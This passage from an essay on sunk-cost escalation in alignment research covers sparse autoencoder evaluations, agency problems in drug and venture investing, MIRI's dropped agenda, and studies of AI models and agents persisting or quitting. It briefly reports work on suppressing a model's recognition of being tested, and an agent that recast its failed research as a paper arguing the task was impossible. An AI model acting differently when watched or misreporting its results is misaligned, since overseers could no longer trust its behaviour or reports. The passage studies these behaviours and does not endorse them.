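The researchers also found that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity had lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data, a weakness that tests on familiar data had hidden. They trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of on the activity itself. With the original Gemma Scope autoencoders, this lowered the score by only 0.002 on test data similar to the training data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data.

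The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this before the main comparison, so the linear probe also got cleaner data. Without the autoencoders, the probe might have done worse on unfamiliar data, although Kantamneni and colleagues separately showed that simpler methods can also find such flaws.

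### Why the team cut back

Smith and his colleagues called the probe results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify changing direction. Studies by other groups also influenced them. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of detector on many datasets and found that autoencoders rarely did better. Farrell and colleagues had poor results with unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model), as did Wu and colleagues with steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity). Bricken and colleagues did find a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse.

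The outside studies mattered because a good method can fail on a badly chosen task. Suppose a useful method would beat the simple alternatives on half of the tasks it is tested on, and a useless one on a tenth. If a team starts with even odds that the method is useful, one failure lowers the chance to 36%, and four independent failures lower it to 9%. One success after that would raise it to 32%. Because a single success can change the estimate this much, it matters whether the success is convincing, and the DeepMind team thought that most of the successes so far came from rather narrow or artificial settings. The failures were also not fully independent, because the studies tested similar tools.

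In March 2025 the team announced that it would give autoencoder research lower priority, at least in the short term, and explore other areas. It still recommended autoencoders for investigating unexplained behaviour and thought research into their basic limitations was worthwhile. But it no longer expected that a little extra work on them would make models easy to interpret, and it suspected that the field had invested somewhat too much in them.

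By December 2025 the team was more critical of its past approach. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, it said it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on practical tasks instead of by reconstruction and sparsity. It doubted that it could have reached a confident conclusion about autoencoders without such tasks. It also pointed to Anthropic's work on suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests, where the best method was a simple adjustment that researchers had derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Autoencoders did no better, although people had hoped they would find cleaner concepts.

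### Did the test bear on the method's main promise?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the probe experiment tested the general idea that a detector is more reliable if it depends on only a few understandable concepts. In Marks's view, it did not test whether autoencoders represent concepts cleanly or completely, because even a perfect autoencoder, with a feature for every concept in the model, might not produce detectors that work better on unfamiliar data. If the general idea is wrong, the result counts against this use of interpretability in general, not specifically against autoencoders.

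The DeepMind researchers partly agreed. They wrote in the same March post that they had become much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case an autoencoder could be working properly and still lack a feature for it. But in reply to Marks, a team member argued that people need to detect harmful intent, so a tool that does it worse than a simple probe has a practical weakness whatever the reason. The team member also said that the decision had rested on all the evidence, including the known flaws of autoencoders and how hard it had been to find good uses for them.

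Much of this disagreement is about what autoencoders were for. Marks had always treated them as a rough way to group a model's activity, and thought rough understanding could be valuable. For example, a program that predicts people's professions from their biographies may learn to rely on gender. Marks and his colleagues had used autoencoder features to remove that reliance without any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words, a much simpler method, later did well on the same task. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but still thought interpretability could help in harder cases where nobody can collect the right examples. He also agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed.

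Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), offer a way to reconcile the results. They argue that autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on concepts researchers already know about, but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. Detecting harmful requests is a task of the first kind, and finding the question-mark problem is one of the second. The DeepMind team describes another discovery of an unknown concept in its December essay. Researchers studying why models make things up came across features that were active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. Changing these features' activity made the model invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or decline questions it could have answered.

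The DeepMind team had already reached much the same view of what autoencoders are good at. But Marks guessed that finding unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value, and researchers can also make discoveries with other methods. So the success of autoencoders at discovery can justify continued work on them, but not necessarily as much as they received in 2024.

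*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a later study, adds to the doubts about the scores. It used artificial data built from 3,200 known features to check which ones an autoencoder found. In the more realistic of two settings, four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

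They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts at, or close to, their random starting values. If the usual scores measured whether an autoencoder had learned meaningful features, these versions should have scored much lower than fully trained ones. The table shows that they scored almost as high.

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
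| How easily features can be explained | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that a high score on these measures is weak evidence of meaningful features, but it does not prove that trained autoencoders learn nothing. The partly random versions may have learned something useful too. In one of them, each feature could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which is enough to become fairly similar to a concept it was initially unrelated to (a cosine similarity of 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical).

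### Escalation or a reasonable bet?

The 2026 results can't be used to judge the DeepMind team's 2024 decisions. By late 2023, Anthropic's paper *Towards Monosemanticity* and other early work had shown that autoencoders could find recognisable features, such as ones for DNA sequences, in small models. If the method had worked as well on large models, it would have made many other kinds of interpretability research easier, so starting the project was a reasonable bet even if success was unlikely.

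Over the next six months, researchers found that the method still ran on the largest models, and the scores improved. The team had no strong evidence that the features wouldn't be useful, so continuing was not yet escalation. Its measure of progress is easier to criticise, because the team could have seen at the time that it couldn't translate a lower reconstruction error into a more useful tool. Linear probes were already common and easy to run, so it could have compared the method with them earlier.

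An earlier comparison would probably not have ended the project. The team said that even its finished probe experiment wasn't enough by itself to change direction, and in mid-2024 the team would have had fewer outside results to add to it. Autoencoders were also improving quickly, so the team could reasonably have blamed a poor result on immature tools. Testing late therefore probably wasted some months of work on the wrong scores, rather than the whole year.

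Early testing on practical tasks has a drawback too. The December essay describes a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to represent the character. Lindsey's team finds practical tests useful for confirming discoveries but not especially helpful for making them. The DeepMind team thinks exploring this way suits researchers with unusually good judgement and early access to new models. Its own 2024 work was different because it had a target to optimise, but the team learned little from that target.

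When the negative results came, the team tried retraining the autoencoders, found that this wasn't enough, and cut back, even though it had invested heavily and released tools that other researchers used. Someone caught in the "almost working" trap would have kept retraining. The episode therefore looks more like a reasonable bet with a poor measure of progress than like escalation. The team judged itself more harshly, and its judgment deserves some weight, but its December essay also recommends a new way of working, which may make the old way look worse than it did at the time.

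A group that kept trying to lower reconstruction error after March 2025 without responding to the negative results would be closer to escalation than one that used autoencoders to look for unexpected behaviour. The results gave little reason to stop using autoencoders for that purpose.

### Telling convergence from a run of partial successes

A project is converging if its partial successes bring it closer to meeting its goal. The signs below follow from the arithmetic of partial success and the autoencoder case, not from experiments on researchers.

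One sign is the size of successive improvements. Suppose a detector scores 60 and needs 80 to be useful. Four rounds of fixes add 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, bringing it to 75. If each gain continues to be half the previous one, the score will never pass 76, even though every round has set a new record and only 5 points remain. If each round had added 4 points instead, the detector would be at 76 and could reach 80 with one more round. These trends may not continue, but a researcher who expects the next fix to succeed despite shrinking gains should be able to explain what is different about it. This check requires a target, which the reconstruction scores lacked.

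Another useful check is whether a fix works on problems it wasn't designed for. If a team repairs its detector after it fails on one jailbreak, and the detector then handles the next three without changes, the team has probably corrected a general weakness. If each new jailbreak needs its own repair, the team will have to keep making repairs for as long as people invent jailbreaks. A team can also check whether its past near misses led to success more often than its clear failures did.

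Successes count for more if the team chose the tasks in advance. If a useless method has a 10% chance of appearing to beat the alternatives on any one task, a team that tries ten tasks has a 65% chance of at least one apparent success, and may build the next stage of the project around it. Repeating the successful test on new data would usually expose the mistake. A team can also run the same test on a deliberately crippled version of its method, as Korznikov and colleagues did. If the crippled version also passes, passing is weak evidence that the method works.

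Finally, the team can track the gap between its method and the best simple one, with similar effort spent on both. A new technique often improves quickly at first because a whole team is working on it, while the simple method is left unchanged. If an afternoon's work on the simple method gains as much as a month's work on the new one, the new method is no closer to being needed, even though its scores have gone up.

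## Careers, colleagues, funders and AI assistants

A team can find, in an honest comparison, that its method has fallen behind the best simple one and still carry on, because the people who decide would lose something by stopping. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one person decides on behalf of others, such as funders or the public, but has different things to gain and lose.

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, describe such cases by adding a term, b, for whatever the decision-maker personally gains from continuing. In the notation of the first section, the person continues whenever

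p₁V₁ − c₁ + b > p₂V₂ − c₂

In that section's example, the old project was worth 20 and the new one 24, so any b greater than 4 keeps the old project going, even if everyone involved agrees on both numbers.

### Papers and jobs

Academic careers depend heavily on finished papers, and hardly anyone gets credit for a well-judged decision to stop. Suppose the researcher in the example has a 90% chance of getting a paper out of the old project, because most of the experiments exist, and a 50% chance with the new one. If a paper is worth 15 to their career, this adds 13.5 to the value of the old project and 7.5 to the new one. The totals are then 33.5 for the old project and 31.5 for the new one, so the researcher stays. If the new project is in an unfamiliar area, the pivot penalty adds to the pressure to stay.

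Rewards for papers can also make researchers leave a slow project too early for one that will produce a paper sooner, even if the slow project is more useful. These rewards favour whatever a researcher can publish soon, which is often their current project.

Jobs can depend on a project too, and the best field evidence comes from drug companies. Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Companies test a drug first for safety in a small Phase I trial, then for safety and effectiveness in a larger Phase II trial, and finally in a Phase III trial that may involve thousands of patients. In a sample of drugs from large companies, the average cost rose from about $15 million for Phase I to $24 million for Phase II and $86 million for Phase III, so a company has good reason to drop a weak drug early.

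Some of the companies were mature, with drugs on the market and many more in development. Others were at an early stage, with no drugs on the market and only one or two in trials. If an early-stage company drops its drug, it may have to close, or its managers may have to start again on a drug they know less about. Senior managers at a mature company choose among many candidates and have little personal stake in any one.

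| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that went from Phase I to Phase II | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs that went from Phase II to Phase III | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Early-stage companies were more likely than mature ones to move drugs into Phase II, and those drugs did worse. The difference came mostly from early-stage companies with plenty of cash, which got only one of 31 Phase II drugs into Phase III. Those with little cash were only slightly more likely than mature companies to start Phase II, perhaps because they would have had to persuade outside investors to pay for it.

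Other researchers found that small companies' drugs fail more often in later trials and attributed this to inexperience. Guedj and Scharfstein think agency problems explain it better. The role of cash supports them, since inexperience alone wouldn't make rich companies advance so many more drugs than poor ones. But they acknowledge that b in their model could equally stand for over-optimism. A manager who sincerely overrates a drug and has the money to test it will behave like one who knows the drug is weak but wants to keep the company open. The study gives good evidence that single-product companies advance weak candidates, but it can't show what their managers believed.

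An alignment organisation built around one research agenda resembles an early-stage drug company. A large unrestricted grant resembles the company's cash reserve, because it lets the team start the next stage without having to convince an outsider. A laboratory with several agendas can move people between them. The analogy may understate the problem, because a drug trial ends with a count of shrunken tumours, whereas an alignment team may be able to interpret its results as evidence either for or against its agenda.

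### Promises to funders and partners

A grant proposal usually names a method, and the researcher then reports progress on it to a funder who knows far less about the work. If the researcher stops, the funder can't easily tell whether the method failed or the researcher managed the project badly, and may think less of them either way. Even an able researcher therefore has a reason to continue with a failing method, since an optimistic annual report attracts less suspicion than stopping early.

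Venture capital offers some evidence that quitting damages a reputation. Venture capital firms often invest in a young company as a syndicate, and sometimes one of them withdraws. A study summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017) found that firms with a higher proportion of withdrawals on their record were less likely to be chosen as partners. Firms that had previously worked with the abandoned co-investors were especially reluctant to choose them, even after the researchers controlled for the general damage to reputation. Partners may be right to avoid an unreliable firm, but if they also avoid firms that withdrew for good reasons, it can be sensible for a firm to stay in a bad investment.

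Venture capital firms invest in rounds, which gives them regular chances to stop. *Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) combined a study of how these firms make decisions with an analysis of American venture capital investments between 1989 and 2004. The more rounds a firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to end the investment, even though expected returns declined from round to round. Guler points to politics inside the firms and pressure from co-investors and limited partners, the outside institutions whose money the firms invest.

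Falling returns alone would be weak evidence of escalation. Companies that survive to later rounds tend to be safer and more expensive, so investors should expect to earn less from them and to abandon fewer of them. Whether the pattern shows escalation depends on how well the analysis separates this effect from a reluctance to stop. Guler's study of the decision process helps because it gives a reason for the pattern that doesn't rely on the returns.

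Guler also warns that safeguards against one person's bias can create political pressures. A committee can overrule a partner who has become attached to a company, but its members may also support one another's weak investments to avoid conflict. Rita McGrath, a management scholar and colleague of Guler's, expects ordinary companies to find stopping even harder than venture capitalists do, since venture capitalists are investment professionals. Research funders may be more like ordinary companies, because few of them ever learn what a grant was worth.

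A funder's experience may matter most when a project is failing. Guler (2007), in *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options*, found that a firm's experience in an industry helped explain how it handled unsuccessful companies but not successful ones. Guler suggests that signs of progress are fairly easy to read, while signs of failure are more ambiguous. A funder without technical staff may therefore recognise a successful alignment project as well as other funders do, but be slow to notice a failing one.

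### Bad news on its way up

The person who could stop a project may never hear how badly it is going. If a research programme has three levels between the experiments and the director, and people at each level pass on 70% of the problems they hear about, the director learns of about a third of the problems. The director may judge those well and still fund the programme for another year.

A 2018 review by Dustin Sleesman, Anna Lennard, Gerry McNamara and Donald Conlon looked at escalation in organisations. In one study it covered, which Sleesman describes in *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, chief executives tended to persist with failing strategies. Their managers often reinforced those strategies because they were afraid to disagree openly, and outside analysts made matters worse by praising the executives as bold and decisive.

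Another study examined an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade, despite patients' complaints, rising death rates and outside investigations. The hospital had a strong culture of optimism, in which employees focused on positive feedback and dismissed evidence of mistakes. Staff who rarely hear bad news discussed may not only keep quiet about it but also stop recognising it.

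Software projects are a closer comparison with research because nobody can see how close they are to being finished. Mark Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai surveyed information-systems auditors for *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000). The answers suggested that 30–40% of software projects escalate to some degree, and that those projects do worse on budget, schedule and results. The percentage is rough because the auditors were judging from memory and may remember troubled projects best.

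Keil and his colleagues then tested how well four theories could distinguish the escalated projects from the others. Agency theory, self-justification theory and prospect theory all helped, but approach–avoidance theory was the most accurate. It treats escalation as a contest between forces that push people to continue and forces that push them to stop, and it includes the completion effect. So conflicting interests seem to play a part in escalation in software projects, but they don't seem to be the main explanation.

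A junior researcher on an alignment team may have to report a negative result to the person who invented the method and who will also write the researcher's letters of recommendation. Even a leader who wants to hear the result may not find out if the researcher first spends another month looking for a bug.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, has described ending one of its own research lines. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning systems. At the end of 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had largely failed, in the sense that neither Soares nor the co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky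 had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. The work stopped partly because the leaders thought it was moving too slowly given how soon powerful AI might arrive, and that the time would be better spent looking for something else. This argument from opportunity cost doesn't require proof that the approach could never work.

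Several of the usual pressures to continue were weak. MIRI kept most of this research private, so nobody needed to continue in order to publish. The people who judged the work had also set its direction, so bad news didn't have to pass through many people to reach them. Earlier in 2020, MIRI had received its largest grant to date as general support, so it could drop the project without returning the money.

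MIRI also faced other pressures to continue. It had recruited engineers for the work, so some jobs depended on it, and its leaders had publicly backed the new directions. The leaders also knew much more than their donors, who could not read the results, so they could have gone on reporting steady progress for years. Secrecy removed the pressure to publish, but it also removed outside criticism that might have ended the project sooner.

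Readers can't tell from MIRI's account whether MIRI stopped at the right time. Continuing for a year after the disappointing 2019 report could have been escalation or a fair last attempt, and an outsider would need the unpublished results to know which. The case does show that an organisation can admit failure while its funders know little about the work, at least when its funding isn't tied to the project.

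### AI models as advisers

An AI model has no career to protect, which might make it a good adviser on whether to stop a project. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested this in 6,500 trials with o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. In 2,000 of them, the model did Staw's investment task alone. The table compares how much of $20 million the model and Staw's students gave, on average, to the originally chosen division.

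| First decision | Division then did | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Badly | $13.1 million | $4.65 million |
| Someone else's | Badly | $9.4 million | $5.18 million |
| Their own | Well | $9.2 million | $14.41 million |
| Someone else's | Well | $8.4 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money towards whichever division was doing better, and cut a failing division slightly more if it had chosen that division itself. This may be partly because the prompt in that condition said that senior managers were watching and that the model's job depended on sound judgement. The prompt also kept the dates and divisions of Staw's famous experiment, which the model's training data probably described.

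In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had a plan for the money. After a failure, it never supported a plan to reinvest in the same division. But the paper sometimes describes its score as support for the vice-president's plan and sometimes as support for escalation, so the other results from these trials are hard to interpret.

Barkett and colleagues ran 500 conversations in which two models discussed an investment decision over three rounds of messages. The decision concerned a division that had done badly after the first investment. The conversations ended in escalation 46.2% of the time when one model had the final say and the other only advised, and 99.2% of the time when the two were peers. If this holds more widely, asking a second model for its opinion could make a decision worse.

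The difference between the two groups is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. In every conversation, the models were responsible for an earlier failed decision, so the experiment can't show whether responsibility mattered. It also didn't include a single model working through the same number of messages for comparison. One column of the results is supposed to give the average share of money for one division, but it repeats the escalation rates and doesn't fit the overall average of 48.7%. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

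In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive who had championed a now-failing division for more than twenty years. The executive's stock options were tied to that division, their job was at risk, and they were going through a divorce while paying for a child's college. The model was also told to weigh the executive's legacy. On average, it gave the failing division 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

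This is weak evidence that the model misjudged the investment. An executive with such stock options has a large b, as the drug managers did, and might sensibly favour the failing division for personal reasons. The model may have played that role well. Barkett and colleagues compared the allocation with an even split, although nobody knows what the right split was, and they did not run a version without the personal pressures. The quartiles they report also imply that about half or more of the 2,000 trials ended in one of two exact allocations, 64.61% or 83.60%, so the results vary much less than one would expect from that many trials.

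Later tests on single models have found little sunk-cost bias. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, versions of classic experiments. The prompts either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook story or invented content. The sunk-cost effect did not appear under any of these conditions. Naming the experiment did change the results of a famous conformity test, in which the model followed a group's obviously wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

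Models differ more when they have to pursue a goal over many steps. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game much like the fishing-net game described earlier. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do, while other models persisted far more or far less. So a model that correctly ignores sunk costs in a short story may still stick with a goal for too long.

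Warning a model about bias doesn't reliably reduce it. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on three older models. They helped with some kinds of bias but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of four that included sunk cost and anchoring. Because the figure covers the whole group, it is weak evidence about sunk cost specifically.

When researchers ask a model for advice, the model relies on their description of the situation. If they say they have championed the method for two years and that a grant depends on it, they give the model a mild version of the finance executive's persona. Its advice may then serve their career, even though they wanted to know what was best for the research.

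### AI agents that do the research

AI agents can also do the research themselves, and they then accumulate their own record of past work. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a record of failed work keeps an agent pursuing the wrong approach. Each agent searched a small set of documents to answer a question about an invented world, such as which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. Some agents started with a record of ten searches that followed a dead end, and others with an equally long record about irrelevant documents. All then had twelve more actions to find the productive route.

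Eight of the nine models found that route less often after a dead end than after an irrelevant record. For seven of them, the rate fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 5, for example, found the route every time after the irrelevant record and 85% of the time after the dead end. The rate for the eighth, Qwen3-Next, fell from 87% to 23.5%.

The agents behaved much the same whether the prompt described the earlier searches as their own or as another assistant's. Self-justification would predict more persistence with their own work, so it is an unlikely explanation. Sunk cost isn't a very good explanation either, because most of Qwen3-Next's drop had already appeared after two dead-end searches, when little effort had gone into the path. The names in the dead-end record were also connected with the question, unlike those in the irrelevant record, so the agents may simply have followed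 them as leads.

Starting a fresh agent would remove the misleading leads, but also any knowledge of what had failed. The same problem arises with the imaginary colleague who takes over a project.

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through about 100 experiments over ten weeks as it tried to improve an unusual design for an image-recognition network. The first change it kept produced about 80% of the total gain on the first benchmark. Later in that phase, the agent tried 29 variations, and only six helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. It did not recognise that this kind of change was exhausted, and progress resumed only after people gave it access to research papers and permission to make larger changes to the code.

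The pattern came back near the end. The agent found an improvement of 0.26 points, then tried five variations on it, all of which failed. In its notes, it repeatedly recommended switching to a fundamentally different approach, but its next proposal was usually another variation.

Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the rules they had given the agent. After each experiment, it kept a change if the score improved and otherwise reversed it. A bold redesign that needed three steps to improve the score would be reversed after the first, so only small changes to the current best design were likely to survive. The agent also became more cautious after bold failures. This explanation is plausible but untested, because there was only one run and no comparison under different rules. If it is right, the agent resembles a researcher whose employer judges them by how many papers they publish, since in both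 cases a sound assessment of the project has little influence on what happens next.

AI agents can give up too early and persist too long in the same project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one of them about how to control the personas that language models adopt. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's two submissions and rejected both.

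Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small, weak experiments. The one working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. After that, neither agent fundamentally changed its approach. An AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of money can't explain why they didn't start again.

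Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they didn't have one. This may be part of the reason one agent turned its failed attempts into a paper arguing that the task was impossible. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems. Two research questions are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.

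Developers of other research agents describe both errors. *Agon* (2026) reports that its system would abandon an idea after one negative experiment, when a bug in the code was the more likely explanation. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that agents commonly fail by holding to a research direction too rigidly or changing it too readily. Its agents have to review their recent experiments and decide whether they have been giving up without understanding why something failed or endlessly studying a futile method. They also have to write themselves a policy for when to change direction.

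A lab that hands alignment experiments to such agents could therefore get misleading evidence in either direction. An agent that quits after one weak test may make a good method look hopeless, and one that keeps adjusting a poor method will report one small gain after another. Someone who reads only the final report would have trouble telling which had happened, so they also need a record of what the agent tried and when it stopped.

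## What individual researchers can do, and how well it has been tested

Researchers can do little about how journals and funders reward them, but they can change how they make their own decisions. Psychologists have tested several debiasing practices, which are habits or exercises meant to reduce a systematic error of judgement, and alignment researchers have added advice of their own. The evidence varies a great deal, so it helps to grade each practice on a scale with four levels:

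- Tested in the field: the practice improved decisions that people made about their own projects or money.
- Replicated in experiments: at least two separate teams found that it worked.
- Shown in one or a few experiments: the evidence comes from one team, or from a few experiments that nobody outside the team has confirmed.
- Untested: the advice rests on experience or argument.

| Practice | Level of evidence | What the tests measured |
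|---|---|---|
| Learning the sunk-cost principle | Replicated in experiments | Answers to questions, and people's reports of their own behaviour |
| Listing alternatives | One or a few experiments | Whether people chose the option in front of them |
| Short mindfulness exercise | One or a few experiments | Answers to sunk-cost problems |
| Self-affirmation | One or a few experiments | Investment in an imaginary failing division or employee |
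| Thinking about gains | One or a few experiments | Commitment in laboratory decisions |
| If-then plans | One or a few experiments | Leaving a failing strategy in a laboratory task |
| Describing stopping as an action | One or a few experiments | Willingness to continue an imaginary project |
| Asking what one would choose from scratch | Untested | Nothing yet |
| Premortem | Untested as a way to end failing projects | Confidence in a plan |

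None of these practices reaches the top level, and none of the experiments measured whether researchers made better decisions about their own projects.

### Learning the sunk-cost principle

The pooled results for business students and managers showed that familiarity with economics doesn't reliably prevent sunk-cost errors. Practice with the principle itself seems to work better. In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990) randomly assigned some people with no background in the subject to a brief lesson on rules such as ignoring sunk costs. The lesson changed how they reasoned and what they reported doing in daily life.

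The lesson took less than an hour, as Nisbett explains in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* Two weeks later, the researchers phoned the students, pretending to conduct an opinion poll, and asked questions that looked nothing like the ones in the lesson. The trained students still applied the rules more often than the untrained ones. The disguise matters because students who recognise a test may give the answer their teacher wants. But the poll relied on students' reports of their own behaviour, which are weaker evidence than records of what they did.

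A much longer course had a much larger effect. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in critical thinking classes with 284 in other philosophy classes at the same university. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort they have already put in. Once students agreed that this was a bad reason, they spent the rest of the semester looking for the same mistake in harder cases. When a student missed the mistake, the teacher reminded them of the rule they had accepted.

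On the test, students rated how much reason a set of facts gave to accept a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). For an argument that relied on sunk costs, the trained students' average rating fell from 5.4 to 1.4 over the semester, while the other students' stayed at about 5.5. The difference was very large (d = 2.01). Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered a new question about sunk costs. Those who had taken the course gave an average rating of 1.9, and the others 4.2. Bishop and colleagues note that successful debiasing usually has an effect of about d = 0.5, and that researchers seldom check for the effect after more than a few weeks.

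The students chose their own classes, so those who wanted to think critically may have learned more readily. One of the researchers also taught the course, and every test used the same format, with a single question for each rule. The trained students did not become suspicious of every argument, since they rated a sound argument for a course of action at 5.9 after the training, close to their earlier 6.1. An earlier study by the same team, with 395 students, also found an improvement that lasted 19 weeks. The team calls its research a field experiment because it took place in ordinary classes, but judging a written argument is very different from deciding whether to abandon one's own work.

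Shorter lessons have a smaller effect. In *Does Learning Economics Make You Less Susceptible to the Sunk Cost Fallacy?*, Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer (2025) tested a lesson of 10 to 12 minutes that included the song "Let It Go" from *Frozen*. They gave 256 students eight sunk-cost questions at the start of the semester and again right after the lesson. The average susceptibility score fell from 10.4 to 8.8 out of 40, a drop of about a quarter of the spread between students. The study had no comparison group without the lesson, so other teaching in the first half of the semester could have contributed.

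The improvement was statistically significant for questions about money, effort and emotions, but not for those about time. Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer suspect that students place a low value on their time. Low initial scores can't explain the difference, because students began at about a quarter of the maximum for both time and money. This result makes the lesson less promising for researchers, who mostly invest time. Soman had found that a class on opportunity cost made people more susceptible to sunk time, although the later replication did not find this.

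The evidence on academics comes from a 1993 survey, not a test of training. Larrick, Nisbett and Morgan asked economists, biologists and humanities professors at the University of Michigan about policy problems and everyday choices. One question was whether the university should replace an old hospital that had been extremely expensive to build. According to Nisbett, the economists were much more likely to ignore such past costs, while the biologists and humanities professors did little better than their students. Years of research alone therefore don't seem to teach people to ignore sunk costs.

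Learning the sunk-cost principle can stop a researcher from treating eight months of past work as a reason to continue, but it can't correct an over-optimistic estimate of the project's chances. The classroom tests don't measure that error, because students in them judge whether a stated reason is good.

### Making the alternatives visible

A researcher who asks only "Is this project still worthwhile?" will often answer yes, because many projects are worth more than nothing. The question leaves out the opportunity cost. In the first section's example, the old project is worth 20 and the alternative is worth 24. A researcher who doesn't write down the alternative may see the 20 as a good reason to continue.

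In two experiments published in 1998, Jones and colleagues presented people with one option and asked some of them to write five to ten sentences about what they could do instead. Bishop and colleagues report that those who wrote the sentences were less likely to choose the original option (d = 0.49 and 0.67). In 2011, Spiller found that people thought more about opportunity costs when the experiment made them more aware that their resources were limited, for example by giving them a budget for a week instead of a month (d = 0.50).

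These effects are respectable, but neither set of results shows that people leave a failing project sooner. Choosing a new project is easier than giving one up after a year of work. The practice does fit what Holton and colleagues found in the fishing-net game, where players paid less attention to better alternatives as their nets filled. A researcher who scheduled an hour to write down other projects would look at alternatives even when the current project seemed to be going well.

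The list can also mislead. New ideas have had no chance to fail yet, and the best-looking one is often one the researcher has overestimated. Suppose five alternatives are each really worth 18, but each estimate is equally likely to be 6 too high or 6 too low. There is a 97% chance that at least one will appear to be worth 24. A researcher whose current project is worth 20 would then leave it for one worth 18. Spending a few days on the best-looking alternative before switching would expose some of these errors.

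Bishop and colleagues taught their students to ignore sunk costs and consider alternatives. The course lowered the students' average rating of an argument that neglected better options from 5.4 to 2.2, and the average was still 2.3 among those who answered the survey sixteen months later. The students learned to notice when someone else's argument left out alternatives, which is useful but easier than thinking of good alternatives to one's own project.

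### Exercises that change how a failure feels

Some practices try to make the failure less upsetting or the past less prominent, rather than change how the researcher reasons. In *Debiasing the Mind through Meditation*, Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade (2014) tested mindfulness meditation, which directs attention to the present moment. They first found that people who were generally more mindful resisted the sunk-cost bias better. In three experiments, they then compared 15 minutes of mindfulness meditation with 15 minutes of letting the mind wander. Those who meditated showed less sunk-cost bias afterwards, with effects of d = 0.75, 0.49 and 0.67.

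Meditation might work by drawing attention away from past spending, and the last experiment tested whether a change in people's focus on the past, present or future explained the result. But mind-wandering may not be a neutral comparison, since people who let their thoughts drift could dwell on past losses. Meditating for fifteen minutes before a decision takes little of a researcher's time, but the experiments measured the effect immediately, so they give no reason to expect it to influence a choice made a month later.

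In another exercise, people reflect on their thoughts and feelings about moving on. Strough and colleagues found in 2016 that this reduced sunk-cost bias slightly (d = 0.29). Other participants thought about how they might improve the situation, which researchers in the "almost working" trap have usually done already.

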